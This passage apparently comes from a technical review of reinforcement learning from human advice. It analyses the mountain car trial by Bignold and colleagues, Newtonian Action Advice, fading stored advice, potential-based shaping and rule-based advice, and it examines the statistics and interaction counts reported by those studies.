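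A fairer test of people's accuracy would show everyone the same recorded actions and ask each person to judge some and recommend alternatives to the rest. Having tried both kinds of advice, each person could also say which they preferred. The trial was meant to find this out, but nobody in it used both kinds.

### Small groups and a generous threshold

Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05. Bignold and colleagues used a threshold of 0.1146 instead, mainly because they had so few participants. That threshold equals the p-value they obtained for how well the agent followed advice, which suggests they chose it after seeing the results.

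A higher threshold makes it easier to detect a real difference with a small group, but it also makes it more likely that a chance difference will count as significant. The trial included six comparisons using this test. If they were independent and the kind of advice had no effect on any of them, the chance of at least one significant result would be about 52% with a threshold of 0.1146, compared with 26% with the usual threshold.

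Only the differences in accuracy and in the number of advised steps are significant at the 0.05 level. If the threshold is divided by six to allow for the six comparisons, only the difference in accuracy remains significant. The claims that people gave recommendations at a higher rate, and that they thought the agent followed recommendations better, are plausible but need a larger trial to test them.

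The amount of advice was also small. Participants gave advice on an average of 9.15 steps each, or 183 in all. The informative group gave more than twice as much advice as the evaluative group, so evaluative advice would account for at most 61 of these steps, or about six per person.

These counts are hard to reconcile with the other results. A typical judge who gave six judgements, at a rate of 27% of steps, would have watched for only about 23 steps, or 11 seconds. That seems too short for an agent to learn a suitable behaviour, yet some agents did. The test result for accuracy also implies that people in the same group differed by only about 7 percentage points, whereas with six judgements each, chance alone would normally make their scores vary by about 20 points. The trial may have counted steps in some other way, but until that is clear, the extremely small p-value for accuracy deserves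 some caution.

The difference in accuracy is probably real. Even with only 61 judgements and 122 recommendations, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points, far less than the measured difference of 46. The accuracy of the judgements is less certain. With 61 judgements, the true figure could easily be 40% or 60%, and the 56% predicted by the simplest latency model would be well within range.

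The trial also does not settle which kind of advice makes an agent learn faster. Bignold and colleagues studied the trainers, and relied on earlier work for the claim that agents learn faster from informative advice. Their accuracy figures are a good reason to expect this on the mountain car, but a system that dealt better with late judgements might narrow the gap.

### Other comparisons with people

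There seems to be no direct replication of the trial, but two other studies with people had similar results. Kircher's master's thesis, *Learning from Human Feedback* (2019), compared interactive learning algorithms and found that advice worked better than feedback in most of the experiments with real users. In *Newtonian Action Advice*, people trained one agent by recommending actions and another by criticising its actions, and recommending actions could lead to higher reward and less frustration.

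Small samples are common in this field. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) covers 20 studies in which people gave feedback to robots, and ten of those had fewer than 25 participants. Most of the larger studies didn't recruit the robots' intended users. The review lists only two studies that measured whether the feedback was correct and one that measured its timing. The mountain car trial was also small, but it collected unusually useful information by comparison.

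Coroiu and colleagues also ran their own virtual reality experiment on how a robot should move around people. Some participants gave feedback when the system asked for it, while others gave it when they chose. The volunteered feedback better reflected how safe participants felt. Both groups in the mountain car trial were free to choose when to speak, so this effect can't explain the difference between them. But it is a reason to be careful about making people respond at every step to collect more advice.

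Much recent work compares ways of collecting judgements without testing them against recommendations. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines six types of feedback, including scores from 1 to 10 and choices between two pieces of behaviour. Researchers often ask for such choices because they assume people find comparing easier than scoring.

The design of the interface may matter too. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), ten expert users spent 21 minutes giving feedback with each of two tools for comparing recorded behaviours. One tool showed two behaviours at a time, while the other let users compare whole groups. The group tool produced better policies in seven of the ten sessions. The paper does not claim that this result is statistically significant. If the tools were equally good, the group tool would still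 do better in at least seven of ten sessions about 17% of the time.

People's judgements can be useful even when they are inconsistent, if the system gives people time to respond. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated recorded behaviour on Reacher, a simulated arm task. Unlike a simulated trainer, they often gave different ratings to attempts that had earned similar rewards. Yet agents trained on their ratings performed only slightly worse than agents trained on simulated ones. Because the participants rated whole stretches of behaviour, a slow response was not matched to the wrong action.

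## Action advice that lasts for a set time, the Newtonian Action Advice study

In the mountain car trial, a late recommendation was usually still correct because the best action tends to stay the same from one step to the next. Samantha Krening and Karen Feigh of the Georgia Institute of Technology built a method around the same fact. In *Newtonian Action Advice*, the trainer says a direction aloud, such as "right", and the agent keeps moving that way for a set number of steps before choosing its own actions again.

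The name refers to Newton's laws of motion. Krening and Feigh compare advising the agent to gently pushing a child on roller skates, who then rolls until friction stops them. They expected people to find such an agent easy to predict, since everyone has experience of moving objects. In the program, though, a counter takes the place of friction, and the agent follows the advice completely until the counter runs out.

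### How the algorithm works

The agent learns from rewards by Bayesian Q-learning, as in Advise, and also keeps a list of advice with at most one entry per state. The designer chooses the duration, S, in steps. At every step, the agent goes through this procedure:

1. It listens for advice. If the trainer names a direction, the agent stores it for the present state, replacing any older entry, and makes it the current instruction.
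2. If there is a current instruction, the agent follows it and adds 1 to the counter. If the present state has no entry yet, the agent stores the instruction there too. When the counter reaches S, the instruction ends and the counter goes back to 0.
3. If there is no current instruction but the state has an entry, the agent follows the entry.
4. If there is neither, the Q-learning algorithm chooses the action.
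5. The agent acts and updates its Q values from the reward, whatever the source of the action.

The instruction ends after S steps, but the agent follows the entries it leaves behind on every later visit to those states, until the trainer gives different advice there. A designer could let the agent occasionally ignore stored advice to explore. Krening and Feigh decided against this because they had found that people became more frustrated when the agent seemed to disregard them.

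To set S, the designer multiplies the desired duration in seconds by the number of steps per second. Krening and Feigh suggest starting with 2 to 8 seconds, which is 4 to 16 steps in a game that runs at two steps per second. They advise against anything under half a second, because the trainer might not notice that the agent had obeyed. Commands that take many steps to carry out, such as "go to the door", need a smaller S.

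### One instruction on a small grid

Suppose the agent is in square 1 of a corridor that runs to the right and then turns down. The table compares three ways to get it to the turn.

| Turning | Advice | Interactions | Entries stored | Where the agent is after five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square 6 | "Right" once, lasting five steps | 1 | "Right" in squares 1 to 5 | At the turning |
| Square 6 | "Right" five times, lasting one step each | 5 | "Right" in squares 1 to 5 | At the turning |
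| Square 4 | "Right" once, lasting five steps | 1 | "Right" in squares 1 to 4 | At the turning, after pushing against the wall twice |

With the turning in square 6, one instruction leaves exactly the same entries as five separate recommendations, for a fifth of the interactions.

With the turning in square 4, the agent wastes two steps pushing against the wall, and the problem continues after the instruction ends. The agent is still in square 4, where the stored advice is now "right", so it keeps pushing against the wall until the trainer speaks. Its Q values may already favour "down", but it doesn't use them in a state with stored advice. If the trainer says "down", this replaces the stored advice, and the agent moves correctly from that square from then on. She has then used two interactions, where one-step advice would have taken four, so the longer duration still saves work if she is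 watching.

In the published algorithm, a correction can expire too early because a new instruction doesn't reset the counter. If the trainer says "down" after three steps of "right", "down" lasts only two steps.

Reversing direction causes a worse problem. Suppose the agent has gone right from square 1 to square 6 and the trainer then says "left". The agent moves back to square 1, but squares 2 to 5 keep their old "right" entries, because an instruction in progress fills only empty entries. Without further advice, the agent goes right again to square 6, where the entry is "left", and then moves back and forth between squares 5 and 6 until the trainer intervenes. The program in the experiments may have handled this differently, and replacing every entry along the way would fix the problem.

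### Tests with a simulated trainer

Krening and Feigh tested the method in Radiation World, a grid game built in a Minecraft environment. The agent has to find an injured person and take him to the exit while avoiding a radiation leak.

When each instruction lasted five steps (S = 5), a simulated trainer needed two instructions, "down" and "right", to guide the agent along the shortest route. The agent completed it in 10 steps with a reward of 102 in every episode, including the first. This is close to the best case for the method, because the route is five steps down and five to the right, so each leg matches the duration of the advice. If advice had lasted three steps, the trainer would have needed at least four instructions.

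A route that kept away from the radiation took four instructions and 12 steps, and earned a reward of 100. Krening and Feigh don't consider the 2 lost points a failure. They argue that an agent which learns only from reward may eventually abandon the route its trainer wanted, leaving her feeling that it ignored her. Stored advice lets her decide how the agent does the task, though the agent earns somewhat less reward.

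They also gave the simulated trainer a recommended direction for every square and had it give advice on 20%, 50% or 90% of steps. When each recommendation lasted one step, the agent learned in many fewer episodes than it did without advice, and more frequent advice helped more. With advice on 20% of steps, making each recommendation last five steps improved results at first but worsened them later, because the agent followed the advice into walls and kept bumping into them.

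Krening and Feigh blame this on the simulated trainer, which gave advice at random moments, whereas a person would notice the agent at the wall and correct it. That is a fair defence if the person is watching, but one attraction of lasting advice is that the trainer can stop watching. The agent would then have the same trouble.

The last simulation compared action advice with critique, which labels actions "good" or "bad". The labels came from the same recommended directions as the action advice, and the agent used them through Advise, which Krening and Feigh call Policy Shaping. The agent that received critique on 98% of steps learned more slowly than the agent that received action advice on 20%.

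Newtonian Action Advice describes the input to the two agents as equivalent, but the amount of information differed. With four directions to choose from, a recommendation gives an untrained agent 2 bits, while a judgement of a random move gives about 0.81. Given how often each simulated trainer spoke, action advice supplied about 0.4 bits per step and critique about 0.8. The critique agent therefore received more information at the start but still learned more slowly. This is probably because the action advice agent obeyed each recommendation at once and on every later visit, while the critique agent combined the labels with its own estimates. Complete obedience was also safe here, because the simulated trainer gave no deliberately wrong advice. Mesto and Cruz's obedient agent failed badly when its advice was often wrong.

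### The study with 24 people

The participants were aged 18 to 62, and none was an expert in machine learning. According to *Newtonian Action Advice*, they included a piano teacher, a lawyer and a Marine veteran. Each participant trained both agents in Radiation World. Half started with the critique agent and half with the action-advice agent. They trained each agent until it did what they wanted or they wished to stop, then rated the experience from 0 to 10.

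Participants gave both kinds of advice by speaking. For action advice, they used four words: "up", "down", "left" and "right". For critique, they could say anything, such as "That's great" or "You're wasting time", and a program classified their remarks as positive or negative.

| Measure | Result with action advice, compared with critique | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Frustration | Lower | 0.0046 |
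| Transparency (how clearly the agent used the advice) | Higher | 0.00001 |
| Immediacy (how promptly the agent responded) | Higher | 0.000002 |
| Perceived intelligence | Higher | 0.0001 |
| Perceived performance | Higher | 0.035 |
| Average reward | Higher | 0.0000003 |
| Steps per episode | Fewer | 0.0037 |
| Training time | Shorter | 0.0008 |
| Number of inputs from the trainer | No significant difference | 0.26 |

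These results are statistically stronger than most of those from the mountain car trial. Only perceived performance loses its significance when the usual threshold of 0.05 is divided by nine, to about 0.0056, to allow for nine comparisons. Everyone trained both agents, so differences between two groups of people can't explain the results.

The evidence on workload is weaker. Participants didn't rate workload separately, and Krening and Feigh infer from the similar number of inputs that the two agents took equal effort. But a non-significant difference among 24 people doesn't show that the numbers were equal. Someone who gave up on the critique agent in frustration would also have a low count. And since training with action advice took less time, a similar number of inputs means people spoke more often when training that agent.

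### What the trainers said about it

Krening and Feigh analysed the participants' explanations in a companion paper, *Interaction Algorithm Effect on Human Experience with Reinforcement Learning* (2018). *Newtonian Action Advice* summarises the finding: frustration depended mainly on whether people felt powerless, whether they understood the agent's choices, how complex their instructions could be, and whether the agent acted on them immediately. Participants did not mention training time or reward as reasons for their frustration.

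Feigh and Krening's (2018) slides on this research, *The Human Experience in Interactive Machine Learning*, quote some of the participants' comments. One participant felt "powerless to direct future actions" when using critique, especially when the agent was about to jump into the radioactive pit. A trainer using critique could object to the jump only afterwards. Another participant didn't understand how the agent would use critique, and a third wanted to give it more complex advice.

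A second companion paper, *Characteristics that Influence Perceived Intelligence in AI Design* (Feigh and Krening, 2018), reports that people thought the critique agent was less intelligent, without knowing that both agents used the same underlying learning algorithm. The effort of training partly affected their opinion. One participant said that the action-advice agent could do the tasks "with minimal effort", so training the two agents may have felt like different amounts of work even though the number of inputs was similar.

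### What the comparison can't separate

People clearly preferred the study's action-advice agent to its critique agent, but the two differed in more than the type of advice they received. The action-advice agent immediately and visibly followed each recommendation, which could also govern its next several steps, while a judgement only changed the critique agent's chances of choosing an action on later visits. Georgia Tech's news article about the research, *How Will People Teach Robots in the Future?*, attributes the preference to the action-advice agent's visible response.

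The way the program handled speech may also have favoured action advice. The software that sorted critique into positive and negative was trained on film reviews, and its mistakes would have affected only the critique agent. Spoken critique may also have arrived a step too late, as judgements may have in the mountain car trial.

Feigh and Krening's slides describe a follow-up study that removes some of these differences. Another 24 people trained four agents, all of which used Q-learning and took spoken directions. One agent followed each instruction for one step, and another followed it for five. A third followed the advice with a certain probability at each of five steps, and the fourth waited two seconds before following it for five steps.

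People rated the plain five-step agent best overall and found it the least frustrating. The delayed agent was the most frustrating and had the lowest ratings for immediacy, transparency and perceived intelligence. So how long advice lasts and how promptly the agent follows it both affect the trainer's experience, even when the kind of advice stays the same. But the study had no critique agent, so it can't show how much of the original preference would remain if a critique agent responded just as visibly.

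The advantage of five-step advice was less consistent when trainers could see only part of the maze. *Effect of Interaction Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents on Human Satisfaction*, by Srivastava, Frazier and colleagues, tested similar agents with 24 people in a maze without hazards and 30 people in a maze with water that ended the attempt. In this study, trainers used arrow keys, the third agent obeyed 60% of the time, and the delayed agent moved only one step per instruction.

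The five-step agent was again rated the most transparent, but the one-step agent earned the most reward in these mazes, as it had in the earlier, fully visible game. In the maze with water, the delayed agent caused the least frustration, perhaps because trainers wanted time to think when they couldn't see everything. The agent that obeyed 60% of the time was rated worst in both mazes. When people explained what had affected their frustration, 67% in the first maze and 50% in the second mentioned whether the agent followed their advice. Only 29% and 13% mentioned needing to give less instruction.

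The difference between one and five steps may also come partly from the learning algorithm. The five-step agent used Newtonian Action Advice, but the paper describes another algorithm, based on a deep Q-network, for choosing actions from advice.

### Where a fixed duration works

A fixed duration suits tasks in which the same small action is right for many steps in a row, such as moving along a corridor. It also helps if the trainer can see the turn coming and overshooting by a step does little harm. Under these conditions, the trainer only has to speak when the direction changes.

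Making advice last for a set time doesn't always reduce the number of instructions. Srivastava and colleagues found that the five-step agent needed the least advice in the two settings with hazards, but not in the maze without hazards. They suggest that people may have given extra instructions to change the agent's direction before the five steps were over.

The mountain car would be a poor task for this method, even though its best action often stays the same for many steps. The right moment to switch depends on when the car starts rolling back, which happens after a number of steps that varies between swings. If "push right" continued after the car had begun to roll left, the agent would brake the car and lose momentum it needs. It would also store "push right" for each new combination of position and velocity, and repeat the mistake whenever it returned to one of them.

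In Sophie's Kitchen, most instructions should last only one step. Once the agent has picked up the flour, for example, it can't usefully do so again and needs a different instruction for what to do with the flour.

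## Keeping advice for a state and relying on it less over time

The directions that Newtonian Action Advice stores never fade, so the trainer has to keep watching to replace the wrong ones. The agent in Bignold and colleagues' 2021 study also stored advice for the state in which the trainer gave it, but relied on it less with each episode. Both good and bad advice eventually lost their influence, even if nobody corrected the bad advice.

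They tested this on the mountain car task with simulated trainers. In the published results, agents that kept advice needed far fewer interactions with the trainer, and some also learned faster. But much of the reduction in interactions came from a rule that stopped the simulated trainers from repeating advice.

### Wrong recommendations and praise for going in circles

An agent that always obeys stored advice keeps repeating the trainer's mistakes. In the trial with twenty people, about 5% of recommendations were wrong. One agent in the 2021 study stored recommendations for 255 states. At that error rate, about 13 of them would be wrong.

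Stored judgements cause a different problem because they change the reward. On the mountain car, each step has a reward of −1 and approval adds 1. Suppose the trainer has approved of two actions, one that takes the agent from state A to state B and one that takes it back. If the agent applies both judgements every time, each step round this loop earns −1 + 1 = 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, a ten-step route to the goal with no approved actions is worth about −6.5, so the agent prefers to loop for ever.

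This is another positive circuit, but storing the praise makes it harder to escape. Even if the trainer sees the agent going in circles and stops praising it, the agent still receives the stored praise.

On the mountain car, a trainer who praises only the best actions can't create such a loop, because those actions lead to the top. The loop can form only if the trainer makes mistakes or has a generous standard for praise. A simulated trainer that is as inaccurate as the people in the trial praises a wrong action slightly more than half the time. If it judged all three actions in every state, it would praise at least one in 88% of states, so the agent could almost always find an action with no penalty.

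### Rewards that cancel out around a loop

Potential-based shaping is a form of reward shaping that removes the incentive to go in circles. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for states that look more promising. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives this extra reward:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose state A has a potential of 0, state B has a potential of 2, and γ is 0.9. Going from A to B earns 0.9 × 2 − 0 = 1.8, and going back earns 0.9 × 0 − 2 = −2. The −2 comes one step later, so it counts as 0.9 × −2 = −1.8, and the round trip adds nothing in total.

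On a longer path, the potential of every state along the way cancels out in the same manner. After n steps from state s₀ to state sₙ, the discounted total is:

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

If the agent never stops, γⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches −Φ(s₀), whichever route the agent takes. The total is the same when an episode ends at a goal, if the goal's potential is 0. Every policy therefore receives the same extra amount from a given starting state, so the best policy stays the best. Bignold and colleagues credit this 1999 result to Ng, Harada and Russell.

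A trainer's praise doesn't have this form, because "good" applies to an action and the reward isn't subtracted when the agent returns to its earlier state. Someone would have to turn the praise into an estimate of how promising each state is. That estimate would change as more advice came in, but the classical guarantee, as Bahrpeyma notes, is for a potential that doesn't change.

Bignold and colleagues chose the simpler solution of letting the stored praise fade. Once the agent stops applying the praise, it again loses 1 per step when it goes in circles.

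### Following stored advice less often

The 2021 study takes this method, called probabilistic policy reuse, from work by Fernández and Veloso. If the trainer recommends an action now, the agent always takes it and stores it for that state. If the trainer is silent but the state has a stored recommendation, the agent follows it with a probability that starts at 0.8. Otherwise, it makes an ordinary ε-greedy choice. The program also stores the trainer's judgements. When the agent repeats an action that the trainer has judged in that state, the program adds the old judgement to the reward again, with the same probability.

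The agent can recover from a wrong recommendation because it sometimes ignores the advice. Suppose its Q values already favour the right action. With ε at 0.1 and a reuse probability of 0.8, it takes the right action on about 19% of visits. This rises to about 65% when the reuse probability has fallen to 0.3, and to about 93% when it reaches zero. Q-learning updates the entry for whichever action the agent takes, so the agent also learns about the values of other actions when it ignores the advice.

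The probability of reuse "decreases by 5% each episode", which could mean that the program subtracts 0.05 from the probability each time or that it multiplies the probability by 0.95.

| Episodes completed | Reuse probability if the program subtracts 0.05 | Reuse probability if it multiplies by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| 16 | 0 | 0.35 |
| 50 | 0 | 0.06 |
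| 100 | 0 | 0.005 |

If the program applies each stored approval with probability p, a step round the loop has an average reward of −(1 − p), and going round for ever has a value of −10 × (1 − p). At a p of 0.8 that is −2, still much better than the ten-step route's −6.5. The ten-step route becomes the better choice only when p falls below about 0.35, which takes 10 episodes with subtraction and 17 with multiplication.

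The agent then has to unlearn what the praise taught it, but this is quick. With a learning rate of 0.25, if both entries in the loop start at 0 and the praise has stopped completely, their values fall below −6.5 after fewer than 40 trips around it.

The study's wording suggests subtraction, because Bignold and colleagues write that the frequency of the extra reward falls "until zero", and multiplication never quite reaches zero. Later in the paper, they explain a poor result by saying that the fading was too slow and the agent hadn't yet learned to ignore its trainer. But the graph for that experiment covers 250 episodes, and with either formula the agent would have stopped, or nearly stopped, following stored advice long before the end.

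The follow-up study, *A Broad-persistent Advising Approach for Deep Interactive Reinforcement Learning in Robotic Environments*, does not settle the matter. It gives the same starting probability but describes it as decreasing by 5% each step. If that meant subtracting 5 percentage points each step, the probability in the mountain car task would reach zero within 16 steps, before the car had finished its first climb.

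### Six simulated trainers

Bignold and colleagues compared an agent that learned alone with 12 combinations of agent and trainer. Six simulated trainers each advised two agents, one that used advice once and one that kept it. The "realistic" trainers had the average accuracy and availability of the people in the earlier trial, and the "pessimistic" ones had half of each.

| Simulated trainer | Accuracy | Availability | Result when the agent kept advice |
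|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic, judging actions | 100% | 100% | Learned slightly more slowly than when it used advice once |
| Realistic, judging actions | 48.47% | 26.86% | Learned much better, and faster than the agent alone |
| Pessimistic, judging actions | 24.24% | 13.43% | Failed, as it did when it used advice once |
| Optimistic, recommending actions | 100% | 100% | Learned at the same speed |
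| Realistic, recommending actions | 94.87% | 47.32% | Learned faster, almost immediately |
| Pessimistic, recommending actions | 47.44% | 23.66% | Learned more slowly |

Simulated trainers allow an experiment to vary one property of advice while holding the others steady, but in this set of trainers, accuracy and availability fall together. The results therefore can't show whether an agent would do better with a few good recommendations or many mediocre ones.

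The pessimistic judge is also an odd model of a poor trainer, because it is wrong three times out of four, while a trainer who guessed would be wrong only half the time. An agent that knew this could reverse every judgement, as Yamagata and colleagues' agent learned to do, and the reversed judgements would be right 76% of the time.

*An Evaluation Methodology for Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Simulated Users* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2021) lists seven properties of human advice that a simulation might need to copy. They are accuracy, availability, delay, the extent of the trainer's knowledge, preconceptions about the agent, a preference for praise or criticism, and aims that drift over time. The trainers in this comparison copy only accuracy and availability.

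Leaving out people's preference for praise probably makes stored judgements look safer than they are. If the realistic judge is equally likely to be wrong about good and bad actions, it praises about 51% of a random agent's actions, whereas the people it represents gave praise 66% of the time. A judge that was just as accurate but praised more often would give an agent more opportunities to collect rewards in a loop.

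*An Evaluation Methodology for Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Simulated Users* also recommends that simulated trainers vary as real users do, with occasional outliers, rather than all matching the average. The realistic trainers make random mistakes, but they all have the same average accuracy. None of them represents a person who misunderstands momentum and gives the same wrong advice all over the hill, and that is the kind of trainer whose advice would be the riskiest to store.

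### When keeping advice helped

Before comparing the six trainers, Bignold and colleagues tested whether fading was necessary. Two agents stored recommendations from the realistic trainer. One used probabilistic policy reuse to rely on them less over time, and the other always followed them. Both immediately did better than an agent learning alone. For a few episodes, the car's momentum carried the agent that always followed advice through an occasional wrong push. But as it stored advice for more states, it also stored more errors, and eventually it could no longer build enough momentum to climb the hill. The agent with fading advice stayed ahead of the other two.

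This is convincing evidence against storing advice permanently when nobody can correct it. It is weaker evidence against doing so when a person keeps watching, because the simulated trainer never gave advice for the same state twice. The obedient agent therefore had to keep following any bad recommendation it stored, but a person could have replaced it by saying "push right".

Keeping perfect advice either did not affect learning speed or slowed it slightly. The agent that used each piece of advice only once received a correct recommendation at every step, so storing them could not help. Advising at every step takes the trainer great effort, and Bignold and colleagues compare it to supervised learning. Perfect judgements took longer to work than perfect recommendations. The trainer gave most of the judgements in the first few episodes, but the agent needed about twenty episodes to find the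 best route, because a judgement comes only after the action.

Storing advice helps most clearly when the recommendations are realistic. Without storage, the agent received advice on 47% of steps. With storage, it followed recommendations on 80% of its return visits to an advised state in the first episode. This reuse probability stayed above 47% for only 7 episodes if the program lowered it by subtraction, or 11 if by multiplication. By then the agent had probably learned most of what it needed. The agent without storage kept obeying its trainer to the end, so in the last episode it still followed a wrong recommendation on about one step in 40.

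The result for realistic judgements is more surprising, because the agent that stored them learned faster than the one with no trainer even though more than half of them were wrong. Bignold and colleagues point out that the agent can disregard stored advice later, as the probability of following it falls. That explains how it recovered from bad judgements, but not how judgements no better than guesses could have helped it.

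The agent that stored advice may have done better with this trainer simply because it received less bad advice, not because it kept any. It received only 117 judgements in total, and their influence faded. The agent that used advice once received new judgements on 27% of its steps throughout the experiment, and about half of them were wrong. A useful comparison would have been an agent that discarded each judgement after one use but whose trainer stopped after 117.

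Poor recommendations were right slightly less than half the time, and storing them did harm. The agent that used each piece of advice only once received advice on just 24% of steps and chose its own actions on the rest. The agent that stored advice kept repeating the same trainer's mistakes, at least while the reuse probability was high.

### How many interactions persistence saved

In the published figures, the number of interactions fell from 134,590 to 255 with realistic recommendations and from 486,503 to 117 with realistic judgements.

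However, the larger numbers appear to be steps rather than interactions. The graphs in the journal version by Bignold and colleagues cover 500 episodes of at most 1,000 steps, so no experiment could have had more than about 500,000 steps. If 486,503 were the number of interactions, and these occurred on 26.86% of steps, the experiment would have had 1.8 million steps. If it is the total number of steps, the car took an average of 973 per episode, which fits the finding that this agent solved the task but never found the best solution.

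Multiplying steps by availability gives a better estimate of how often each trainer spoke.

| Simulated trainer | Published figure, advice used once | Likely interactions, advice used once | Interactions, advice kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic, judging actions | 58,355 | 58,355 | 668 |
| Realistic, judging actions | 486,503 | About 130,700 | 117 |
| Pessimistic, judging actions | 500,499 | About 67,200 | 47 |
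| Optimistic, recommending actions | 54,083 | 54,083 | 253 |
| Realistic, recommending actions | 134,590 | About 63,700 | 255 |
| Pessimistic, recommending actions | 193,170 | About 45,700 | 63 |

Bignold and colleagues observe that trainers who gave advice less often had more interactions in total, because their agents learned more slowly. The correction also removes this pattern. In the estimated figures, the pessimistic recommender has the fewest interactions of the three.

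The savings are still very large, at about 250 to 1 for realistic recommendations. But the simulated trainer for a persistent agent never advised twice on the same case. However long the experiment ran, there could be at most 400 interactions for recommendations, where a case was a state, and 1,200 for judgements, where a case was an action in a state. The optimistic recommender always gave advice when allowed, so its 253 interactions are the number of states its agent visited.

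The total number of steps helps separate the saving due to this rule from the saving due to faster learning. It can be calculated from the percentages published beside the interaction counts, though two of them seem to have been swapped. The study reports that the pessimistic recommender's 63 interactions were 0.38% of steps, which would mean 33 steps per episode, but even an agent with perfect advice took 108. If the 0.38% belongs to the realistic recommender's 255 interactions, that agent took about 67,100 steps, or 134 per episode, which is much more plausible.

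On that reading, a trainer who gave advice on 47% of those steps would have had about 31,800 interactions. Faster learning therefore accounts for the fall from 63,700 to 31,800, and the rule against repetition accounts for the fall from 31,800 to 255. The rule is reasonable, since there's little point in repeating advice that an agent remembers. But a real trainer would need to know which states she had already covered, and someone watching a car on a hill can't see which of the 400 combinations of position and velocity it is in.

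The figure of 117 for realistic judgements is also doubtful. The published percentage is 0.01%, which implies at least 780,000 steps, more than the experiment allowed. The count also looks too low. With availability of 26.86%, an action that the agent has tried ten times in the same state has a 96% chance of having received a judgement, and an agent that reached the top in hundreds of episodes should have tried far more than 117 combinations of state and action that often. By comparison, the agent with the optimistic judge collected 668 judgements.

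Bignold and colleagues prefer to measure the trainer's effort by the percentage of steps with advice rather than the number. That works for trainers who keep giving advice. For a persistent agent, most steps come after the trainer has finished, so running the experiment for another 500 episodes would roughly halve the percentage without changing the trainer's work.

Even 255 interactions would be a lot to ask of a person. The participants in the human trial each gave advice on about nine steps.

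Stored advice may have lasted longer in the program than the description implies. The pessimistic recommender had 63 interactions. If the swapped percentage of 0.01% is correct, its agent took at least 420,000 steps, or 840 per episode, so it failed to reach the top in most of the 500 episodes. But with either formula, the agent would have chosen its own actions almost all the time after the first hundred episodes. Since recommendations don't change the reward, it should then have learned about as well as the agent with no trainer.

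### Whether advice has to expire

Bignold and colleagues say an agent could deal with wrong advice by identifying and discarding it, or by discarding all advice after a while. They reject the first option because judging a piece of advice requires a full solution to the task, and anyone who had one wouldn't need a learning agent.

The agent can drop a stored "push left" once it has reasonable evidence, not certainty, that another action is better in that one state. Its own Q values can provide this evidence long before it has solved the whole task.

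An agent can detect a wrong action sooner in some states than in others. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1, the discount factor is 0.9, and a wrong action adds two steps. Ten steps from the goal, the wrong action changes the value from −6.51 to −7.18, which the agent can detect after a few visits. Fifty steps from the goal, it changes the value from −9.95 to −9.96, which the agent would need very accurate estimates to notice. The argument for expiry by time therefore has some merit early in training and far from the goal, where advice is also most useful. The main advantage of expiry by time is that it needs no value estimates.

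The drawback of fading is that the agent discards good advice along with bad. About 242 of the 255 realistic recommendations would have been right, but the agent gradually ignored them along with the roughly 13 wrong ones. This does little harm if the agent has already learned the right actions, but Bignold and colleagues acknowledge that fading may reduce performance when advice is completely accurate.

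The reuse probability also seems to fall for all advice at once, based on how many episodes the agent has completed rather than when each piece of advice was given. With subtraction, a recommendation that arrives in the first episode influences the next 15, while one that arrives after 14 episodes starts with a reuse probability of 0.1 and loses all influence two episodes later. An agent often reaches the states near the goal last, so advice for those states may have little influence, and the trainer won't repeat it. Lowering the probability separately for each piece of advice, starting when it is given, would solve this.

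The agent could also find mistakes by asking about each state twice. If the realistic trainer gave two recommendations for each of 255 states, and made its mistakes independently, the two would disagree in about 25 states, and both would be wrong in fewer than one state on average. This would take 510 interactions, twice as many as before but still less than 1% of the 63,700 used when advice isn't stored. The agent could then keep the advice on which both answers agreed and ask a third time about the other states, without needing to know the correct action in any of them.

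Repeating a question won't reveal that a trainer sincerely believes the wrong thing, since she will give the same answer each time. To detect this, the agent has to check whether the advised action turned out well. A slow response or an uncertain expression can give further clues. The agent can combine all these signs into a separate measure of trust for each state, whereas Yamagata and colleagues use a single estimate for each trainer.

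Other researchers have also tried to make agents cope with bad advice. *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback*, by Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, proposes an algorithm for learning from imperfect critics, which may be people or sensors. *CANOR COACH* (Li, 2024) aims to make learning from a teacher's yes-or-no feedback more robust to noise. Both deal with judgements. People's judgements were so inaccurate on the mountain car task that agents need at least as much protection from bad judgements as from bad recommendations.

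Reuse can also depend on both time and the quality of the advice. *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding* (Liang and Cruz, 2026) keeps the starting probability of 0.8 but reduces it more slowly, so that advice lasts longer. Before reusing advice, the agent finds the most similar situations in its memory and checks whether the advice stored for them agrees. If too few of the stored actions match, it doesn't use them. Each piece of advice also has its own reuse rate, and the agent averages the rates of the pieces it has selected.

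Instead of asking the trainer twice, an agent can check a piece of advice against the advice for similar situations. Suppose an agent has two possible actions and finds three similar pieces of advice, each with a 90% chance of being right. If the same action is best in all three situations and the mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. Liang and Cruz used programs as advisers, with accuracies of 100% and 90%, so at most one piece of advice in ten was wrong. The check would be less reliable near the mountain car's turning points, where neighbouring states can require opposite pushes and two correct pieces of advice may disagree.

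## Advice given as rules that cover many states

A rule applies to every state that meets its conditions, so an agent can use it even in states the trainer has never seen. In the second half of their 2021 study, Bignold and colleagues replaced recommendations for single states with rules. On the mountain car task, the agent had needed about 250 stored recommendations, and two rules worked about as well.

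They also used a second task, in which a simulated car drives around a map with obstacles. Eight sensors around the car each detect whether an obstacle is present, and the car's speed has nine possible values from 1 to 5 metres per second. That makes 2⁸ × 9 = 2,304 states. The agent can speed up, slow down, turn 5 degrees left or right, or do nothing. Its reward at each step equals its speed, and a collision subtracts 100.

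If the trainer says "turn right" when there is an obstacle on the left, her advice covers only that state. The rule "if there is an obstacle on the left, turn right" depends on a single sensor, so it applies in half of all states, or 1,152. Many of these never occur on the map, but she doesn't need to know which ones do.

However, half of those 1,152 states also have an obstacle on the right. She could write a longer rule to allow for this, but then she would have to foresee every exception.

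### How ripple-down rules work

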